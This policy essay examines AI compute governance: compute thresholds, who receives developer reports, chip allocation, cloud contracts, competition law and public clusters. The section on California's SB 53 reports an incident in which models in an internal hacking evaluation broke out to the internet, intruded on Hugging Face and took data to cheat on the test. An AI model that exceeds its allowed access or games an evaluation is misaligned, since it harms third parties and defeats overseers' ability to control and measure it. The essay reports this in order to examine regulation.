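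Utility commissions also have the wrong incentives for overseeing clusters. The utilities they regulate earn a return on what they build. If a utility spends $1 billion on new lines, half of it shareholders' money, and the commission allows a 10% return on that half, the shareholders get $50 million a year. Utilities therefore have a reason to welcome clusters, while elected commissioners have a reason to worry about bills. Georgia's voters replaced two commissioners in 2025 after electricity prices rose. More than half of voters in the November 2026 elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Under this pressure, a commission might block a cluster because of concerns about AI and give electricity prices as the reason.

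Energy regulators are better suited to sharing information with an AI regulator. A grid connection request gives a cluster's location, size and opening date, and passing on these details would cost almost nothing extra.

### Who receives developers' reports

AI laws mostly apply to developers and their models. The table compares three of them with Britain's voluntary scheme.

| Scheme | Compute threshold | Who receives reports | Who checks | Maximum fine |
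|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The state Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, by going to court | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
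| British testing | None | The AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | None |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

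The AI Office both regulates AI and promotes its development and use in Europe. If a European start-up trained a model just over the threshold, one part of the office would consider the start-up a success while another would be responsible for regulating it.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which developers design and disclose their own risk management, and the government can check what they say. Developers with revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. A developer that earns $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion.

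Few people understand these laws well enough to help run them, and those people change jobs. Since finishing their work on Singer and colleagues' report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another contributor to the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that the report favours anyone, but they create a clear way for movement between industry and government to influence state AI policy.

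The British institute tests models before release, with their developers' agreement. This doesn't require a compute threshold that would need updating. But Ansari points out that the scheme depends on developers continuing to take part, and the institute can't compel a developer that stops.

Countries that host clusters for foreign companies may know even less about how the clusters are used. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone shipping high-performance American AI chips out of the country to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The government can use this rule to track when chips leave, but not to find out who rents them while they are in Malaysia.

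American state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Congress is moving somewhat the other way. Lau and colleagues report that a redraft of one federal bill would override only weaker state laws.

### The incident that California's law missed

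The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation of hacking skills had found an unknown flaw in a server and used it to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype among the models involved.

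California said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). But SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly, counting loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. If nobody was hurt, a lower compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

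California has since proposed to close that gap. Recommendations published in November would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would have 48 hours to report most incidents. OpenAI itself had asked the state in August to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

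CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A developer below every threshold can still be sued, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Leading models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their compute had usually been too high.

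Suppose one of these models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That exceeds the European threshold, so the AI Office presumes a systemic risk. California and New York don't count it as a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it or report an incident that it causes there. If the developer has also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, the developer needs a safety framework, but only for models of that size. British law doesn't require the developer to submit the model for testing, and the revoked federal order would not have required a report on the training run.

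The cluster could also escape attention. At 40% of peak speed, about 14,600 H100s could complete this run in 100 days. That is a seventh of the number in the old federal cluster rule. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the cluster draws about 20 megawatts, which is below the limits in Texas and Virginia. The big labs train in much larger data centres, so the power rules usually apply to them, but a company that wanted to avoid notice could choose a smaller one.

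Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, and the largest may be among the exceptions. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes training after the first stage. Vladimir Nesov comments there that it is consistent with the top models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan also wrote that many models took "considerably less" than 10^26 but gave no totals, so some might fall below the European threshold as well.

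### A figure only the developer has

Outsiders estimate the compute of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. If satellite images and leaked invoices show that a lab ran 30,000 H100s for 100 days, the run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% of peak speed, or 1.15 × 10^26 at 45%. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply only in the second case. Outsiders would need the lab's logs to determine which figure is right, or whether the chips spent some of those days on a different model.

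An honest developer can also get different compute totals for the same model under different laws. SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model. European guidance also counts compute used to generate artificial training data, and it accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

In all these places the regulator depends on the developer's own estimate of training compute, as Ansari complains. The European regime is a little stronger because most developers of general-purpose models must keep records of their training compute even below 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Office can ask for them. SB 53 does not require a Californian company that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to tell anyone. Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary, and nobody outside Anthropic has published an audit of it. The company had some reason not to disclose the figure,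 since McCandlish acknowledges that the information helps competitors.

Billing records from cloud companies could provide a second figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed but anonymous reports on how operators use their chips. Auditors could also send a small calculation to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return the result in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. Auditors would learn that the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

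Audits also risk capture if the companies being audited choose and pay the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told California's senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. CalMatters reports that the state's advisers want to license auditors and suggest considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Having officials assign auditors would remove much of the pressure.

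### For and against the thresholds

Belfield argues for compute thresholds because they let a regulator impose duties before a model is trained. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but they often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen it or it may have caused harm. A threshold also costs little to administer, and it exempts small firms while covering companies that can afford the paperwork because they can afford the largest training runs.

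But Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming largely from more compute, and concedes that big algorithmic improvements would weaken the argument. Kaplan's figures suggest that such improvements have happened to a considerable extent. California's legislature also warned, in the findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

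OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out the large gains that now come from later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives two examples of this gap from Kaplan. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

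Loss is also harder to check than compute. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the result depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces.

California's November proposals would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and would let the state cap that share. Unlike the other state laws, they would regulate how clusters are used after installation. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel research as something else. None of the proposals is law, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the plan.

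For now, compute still seems useful as a first filter, provided that a regulator can look below the threshold when it has other reasons for concern. Kaplan's figures support a lower threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently. Nobody can confirm that while the competitors keep their compute totals secret. Still, a threshold that applies only to large developers would do little to keep start-ups out of the market, which is the usual worry when an established company asks for stricter rules.

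Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission had followed it, the presumption of systemic risk would not have applied to most of the Claude models of 2026.

### Who should be able to change the number

The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced that power with an annual report in which the Department of Technology recommends changes. California therefore needs a new law to change its 10^26 threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an earlier bill whose text is in AGORA, would have let a state agency set the figure by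 regulation, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

An agency can act within months, but a company has to persuade only a handful of officials, and few voters will notice a change to the exponent in a compute threshold. A legislature works in public and much more slowly. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after SB 53 became law. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the governor signed SB 53 would need less than 10^25 by then.

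The European arrangement is better suited to that pace. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and it can designate a single model without changing the threshold. Elected politicians can block a change to the threshold. Because the AI Office also promotes the industry, the Commission should have to disclose its evidence and its meetings with developers before it raises the threshold.

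## When chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs decide who gets compute

Export licences and reporting thresholds leave most decisions about compute to companies. In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gained the use of a supercomputer that Elon Musk's AI company had built to train a competing model. The two companies, rather than a public body, decided this, and either can end the deal. While chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which orders to fill first, the owner of a data centre decides which customers to accept, and an AI lab decides how to divide its compute between research and paying users.

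### Nvidia's queue

In April 2026 chips were so scarce that even Bryan Catanzaro's research group at Nvidia couldn't get enough, he told Fortune (2026). Nvidia could have raised its prices until demand fell, but Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that it never sells to the highest bidder. He said Nvidia quotes a price, keeps to it and fills orders "first in, first out", although it may serve a later customer first if the earlier one's data centre isn't ready.

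Huang's reason is that customers value a dependable supplier. But a fixed price also makes an early place in the queue valuable. According to Parameter, the rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 some months later. At the higher rate, a cloud company that rents out 10,000 H100s all year takes in $57 million more. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia had barely used its power to raise prices, so much of that gain goes to the customers Nvidia chooses to supply first.

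Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows its rule, because it doesn't publish its order book. Patel suggested that it favours young cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Huang denied this, though he had just said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support. Nvidia has a motive to help such companies because Amazon and Google, unlike CoreWeave, design chips that compete with its own. Patel also cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and was backing it with guarantees of up to $6.3 billion.

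Nvidia also buys from cloud companies. In November 2025, Techstrong IT expected it to become one of the world's largest buyers of cloud capacity, much of it running on Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia can therefore be a cloud company's supplier, shareholder and customer at the same time. A regulator could start checking whether this affects who gets chips first by comparing order and delivery dates.

### Renting from a rival

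Amazon had 28% of the global cloud market in early 2026, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Statista figures cited in UA.News' *ЄС готується визнати хмарні сервіси Amazon і Microsoft гейткіперами*. All three rent computing power to Anthropic and also build or sell models that compete with Claude.

Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI, is a less predictable supplier of compute. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how SpaceX leased Anthropic its Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. The press release mentioned no such right, and it is unclear whether the contract does. In later posts, quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk wrote that SpaceX might want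 the chips back for its own use if compute became "super tight". He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their compute agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By then Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, roughly twice its average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. SpaceX, which owns a competitor of Anthropic, could take away a large part of Anthropic's capacity in three months without giving a reason or relying on a clause about humanity.

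Musk would also lose about $37 billion a year in rent. The prospect of losing that income protects Anthropic well while SpaceX has no better use for the chips, but it would offer little protection if Musk's own models started to need them.

### Buying compute years ahead

Labs try to avoid this kind of dependence by reserving capacity from several suppliers long before they need it. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public, in October 2026. Tom's Hardware drew up a list of the compute contracts it describes, and these are the seven largest with a named supplier and a stated sum:

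| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
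| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure a building in time |

Anthropic's amended prospectus put its long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, but Anthropic owes much of the $900.9 billion whether or not it uses the chips.

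Because of these contracts, a university or start-up that wants a large cluster in 2028 will be limited to the chips that the big labs haven't already reserved.

Large compute deals also give a lab a financial reason to oppose rules that would leave its chips idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. If a regulator stopped all use of that hardware for 90 days, Anthropic would pay around $25 billion for capacity it couldn't use. A pause in training alone would cost less, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers, and it says customers want more than it can supply. But if demand fell, the same pause would cost much more.

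Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers. The rest went mainly to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats compute as "a single, shared resource" and doesn't disclose how it divides it among these uses. California's advisers have proposed quarterly reports that would show regulators how each lab divides its compute.

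### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and together they have promised up to $35 billion more on certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Anthropic has promised to spend about five dollars on Google's cloud for every dollar Google has invested, and about six on Amazon's cloud for every dollar from Amazon. In a similar arrangement in November 2025, Microsoft offered Anthropic up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

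The cloud companies also sell Claude. Sales through their marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these ties "could give rise to conflicts of interest", since the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

Amazon and Google's influence over Anthropic comes from what they supply rather than from votes. Their shares are non-voting, and a single share controlled by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amazon also has a credit line for Anthropic that opens as Amazon meets targets for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so a late delivery would also delay the loan.

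Still, an investor with $23 billion in a customer has a good reason not to deny it chips. Google profits if Claude succeeds, but also if its own Gemini models take Claude's customers. These arrangements probably endanger start-ups without such an investor more than they endanger Anthropic, because nobody who controls a large cluster loses money when those start-ups fail.

Labs with an interest in AI hardware also advise governments on how to regulate it. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to keep the AI Diffusion Rule and tighten parts of it, and Nvidia publicly mocked Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that critics of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, think he wants to shut out competition. Anthropic gains if Chinese labs get fewer chips, and Nvidia gains if they buy more. Either company could be right about the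 national interest, but officials need evidence from people who neither buy nor sell the chips.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposes that cloud companies help governments regulate AI. The companies would secure the hardware and models in their data centres, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. Governments already use banks this way to detect money laundering.

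A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure power use and the traffic between chips without reading the customer's code or data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data steadily for weeks, while serving users takes smaller groups whose load rises and falls with demand. The company can often tell training from serving users and estimate the size of a training run. It would report customers who pass a compute threshold, and could stop serving those who give false identities or break the law.

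Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, half of it at one cloud company and half at another. Each company handles only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so neither would report the run if the threshold were 10^26. Only an agency that received reports from both companies, under a lower threshold, could add up the halves. Criminals use the same trick on banks when they split a large cash deposit into small ones.

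The scheme is also weakest where a lab controls its own hardware. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would have to report on themselves. Anthropic is moving in that direction. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes "Anthropic Direct", a plan to obtain chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented buildings. The landlord of such a building may know little about the computing done there beyond how much electricity it uses.

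An independent cloud company has a financial reason to approve too many customers. At $2.35 an hour, 1,000 H100s bring in about $20.6 million a year. If 30% of that is profit, turning away a suspicious customer costs the company $6.2 million. If the company has only a 5% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed about $124 million to outweigh that profit. A fine capped at twice the value of the contract would be only $41 million, although prosecution or the loss of future chips would deter the company more.

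That calculation assumes the chips would otherwise stand idle. In a shortage, another customer would soon rent them, so turning one away costs the cloud company much less. Cloud companies may therefore look like careful enforcers in 2026 but become careless if supply catches up with demand.

A cloud company with its own lab can also have a reason to refuse too many customers. It might cut off a competitor and cite safety. Musk's remark about harm to humanity is an example of the justification such a company could give, even if he meant it sincerely.

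The proposed answer to both problems is for public rules to decide who gets compute and for companies only to apply them. The law would set the threshold, define which customers a company must refuse and list what a report must contain. Customers could appeal refusals to a public agency, which would also audit approvals. The November 2026 rule on rented chips already requires sellers to obtain data centres' records of their customer checks, but it leaves much to the seller's judgement.

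Banking shows that clear public rules don't remove the profit motive. In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls on money laundering, and the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had held down spending on those controls for years while its profits grew. Banks also close the accounts of whole groups of lawful customers, such as charities working in war zones, because checking them costs more than they bring in. A cloud company might drop a small AI lab from an unpopular country for the same reason.

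### Weak rules, or rules only large firms can afford

People who distrust the industry's role in regulation fear that companies will use their influence to get weak rules or none. They also fear the opposite, that the largest companies will welcome strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

Simple arithmetic supports the second fear. If customer checks, record-keeping and lawyers cost $3 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a cloud company with revenue of $30 million, and 0.003% for one with $100 billion. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also provides evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the law took effect, and dropped small suppliers more often than large ones. Concentration among the suppliers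 rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

The November chip rule could have a similar effect in Southeast Asia, because its exemption for American-owned companies helps Amazon and Microsoft against local competitors. The government's stated security reason is plausible, and there is no public evidence that the American companies asked for the exemption.

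Amazon and Microsoft did support one rule that would have favoured them. In 2025 both backed the GAIN AI Act, according to the Wall Street Journal, while Nvidia opposed it. The bill, which Congress dropped, would have given all American buyers, including start-ups, priority for chips, so it does not look like an attempt to exclude small firms.

In the United States, more evidence supports the fear of weak rules. Nvidia got the H200 decision it wanted, and the AI laws of California and New York do not cover most small developers.

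Political spending also went mostly towards lighter regulation. Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several times as much in 2025. Meta, which owns some of the world's largest clusters, spent about $26 million in 2025. Companies must list the subjects they lobby on but don't have to divide the money among them, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's total concerned data centres rather than, say, children's use of social media. The totals also leave out other ways of winning favour. In October 2025 the White House listed Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to President Trump's new ballroom.

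Election spending was larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules for AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and export controls on chips.

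Most of this money concerned AI regulation in general, and it didn't secure lasting protection for chip sales. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. By then, Nvidia was looking for lobbyists with ties to the Democrats, who had just won both chambers. The company had also started to require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

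### What competition authorities have done

Competition law offers a way to limit private control without a special regulator for compute. In January 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained shares in the labs' revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute, raise the cost of switching clouds and give the investor sensitive information about the lab.

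The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and it imposed no duties. In its prospectus, Anthropic has since confirmed the concern about information. The concern about switching looks weaker for Anthropic, since it now buys from at least seven suppliers and uses four families of chips. But few other developers could sign contracts on that scale.

The findings of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) were stronger than its remedies. It examined the same three partnerships and concluded that it lacked the power to review them as mergers. In July 2025 it finished a 21-month inquiry into the cloud market. Amazon and Microsoft together took as much as 70% of British customers' spending, and technical and commercial barriers made it hard to switch, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The CMA thought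 AI had so far made little difference to competition between cloud providers but expected that to change, as City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports.

In the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for cloud services for the time being. The law firm Macfarlanes called the decision a surprise in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA accepted promises from both companies on the fees for moving data out of their clouds and on making their services work with competitors'. It also announced that it would begin investigating Microsoft's business software in May, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA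 to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

Tech Policy Press notes that the promises are not binding. Some smaller cloud companies had complained during the inquiry that the largest ones had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. In January 2025 the government had appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as the CMA's interim chair, while pressing regulators to do more for economic growth. Public bodies can keep a member with a conflict of interest out of a case, so the appointment is weak evidence that Amazon influenced the result. The government's wish for growth and investment could explain the decision even if Amazon did nothing to influence it.

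The European Commission may soon impose binding rules on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although they don't meet the law's numerical thresholds, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The Commission considers AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. Together the two companies have 55% of the European market, and a final decision is due within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. They would then have six months to comply. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies,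 wants the Commission to investigate Google's cloud as well.

Gatekeepers may not unfairly favour their own services, and they must let customers move their data. These duties would make it easier for a lab to leave Amazon for a competitor, but they wouldn't help much if the competitor had no chips to rent. They also don't determine whom Amazon must serve first in a shortage.

General competition law could reach further up the supply chain. Under guidelines that the Commission published in September 2026, a dominant company may break the law by restricting access to something it developed for others to use, even if they could manage without it. Dominance is unlikely below a market share of 40%, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Amazon has 30% of the European cloud market, but Nvidia's share of AI chips is far above 40%. If a cloud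 company believed that Nvidia had moved it down the queue because it had bought AMD's chips, it could complain to the Commission, which can demand Nvidia's order records.

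## When governments own or direct the clusters

A government can buy some compute of its own if it doesn't want companies alone to decide who gets it. Most public programmes are small and give researchers and start-ups time on shared machines. Some people propose a much bigger, state-led project to build the most capable AI, which could give one government more power over AI than any company now has.

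### Shared clusters for research

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers computing time, mostly on machines that already existed. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). A new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years to run the programme and allocate computing time, but it will not buy hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

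The public machines available through NAIRR had about 1,360 H100-generation chips in January 2026, based on the list in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026). SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 160 times as many chips. If someone could link all 1,360 and run them at 40% of peak speed, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take almost six years. Some of the machines also serve researchers outside the programme.

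EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states, supports 19 "AI factories", centres that offer AI computing and advice alongside public supercomputers. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and is among the world's ten most powerful systems, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

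Britain's AI Research Resource began with 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge. The government has since paid for a larger system in Cambridge with AMD chips, and it plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030. California's CalCompute has no chips yet. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.

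| Programme | Who allocates time | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Peer reviewers pick projects, and a committee matches them to machines | Fit with the programme's priorities, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and a justified estimate |
| EU AI factories | EuroHPC for the EU's share, the host country for the rest | Quality, likely impact and a workable plan |
| AI Research Resource | The British science ministry and its research funding agency | Technical feasibility and, for large awards, fit with national priorities |
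| CalCompute | Undecided | Undecided, though the law calls for public benefit and wider access |

The NAIRR committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative from every supplier, so a company can learn which researchers want compute and what for. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners. That doesn't help a researcher who needs OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to study their faults. NAIRR does publish the name and award of every project leader, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

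Donated computing can also disappear. Nvidia initially offered NAIRR about $30 million in resources, according to FedTech (2024). By January 2026, Dahan listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". Public ownership only partly protects researchers from this, because all 1,360 of the newest chips in the public machines are Nvidia's. EuroHPC's next very large system, due in 2027, will use AMD chips, which gives Europe a second supplier, also from outside Europe.

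### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", much larger clusters that could train advanced models. €10 billion of public money is meant to attract €20 billion from investors. The winning consortia will build and run the sites, while EuroHPC and 18 member states jointly buy computing time on them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Governments will be able to allocate the time they buy, but they won't control the rest of the cluster as an owner would.

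Much of the public money is uncertain. In the first phase, the EU offers up to €100 million each for four smaller projects and €200 million each for three larger ones, or €1 billion in all. The other €4 billion of the EU's share, planned for a second phase, depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that politicians have not yet agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

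*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 advanced chips per site, but the tender terms in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* require multiples of what Europe's most powerful AI factory has now. If that factory is JUPITER, only the three larger sites would come close to 100,000 chips, and only after the second phase. Even then, each would have less than half as many chips as Colossus 1.

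Companies have been slow to bid. The Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It has since extended the deadline for the larger sites to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Several groups are preparing bids. One, described in TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, includes Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers.

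Fakti.bg, summarising another outlet's interviews, gives two reasons for the hesitation. The Commission says public funds will cover 34% of a project's costs, but the money pays only for the chips. If chips make up 60% of the total bill, the public share is about 20%. Sites must also reserve half their capacity for training, although industry experts put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models. If demand in that ratio filled the half for running models, training would occupy 21% of the site and 29% would stand idle.

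When the Commission is short of bidders, it is in a weak position to insist on conditions they dislike. It will also depend on American suppliers. After a trade deal with the United States, it signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, and all three need to stay on good terms with the US export authorities.

### An allied project to build the most capable AI

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would train the most capable models itself. The US government, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would pool money and expertise. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter is a better comparison because AI has military uses, but admits the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost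 overruns.

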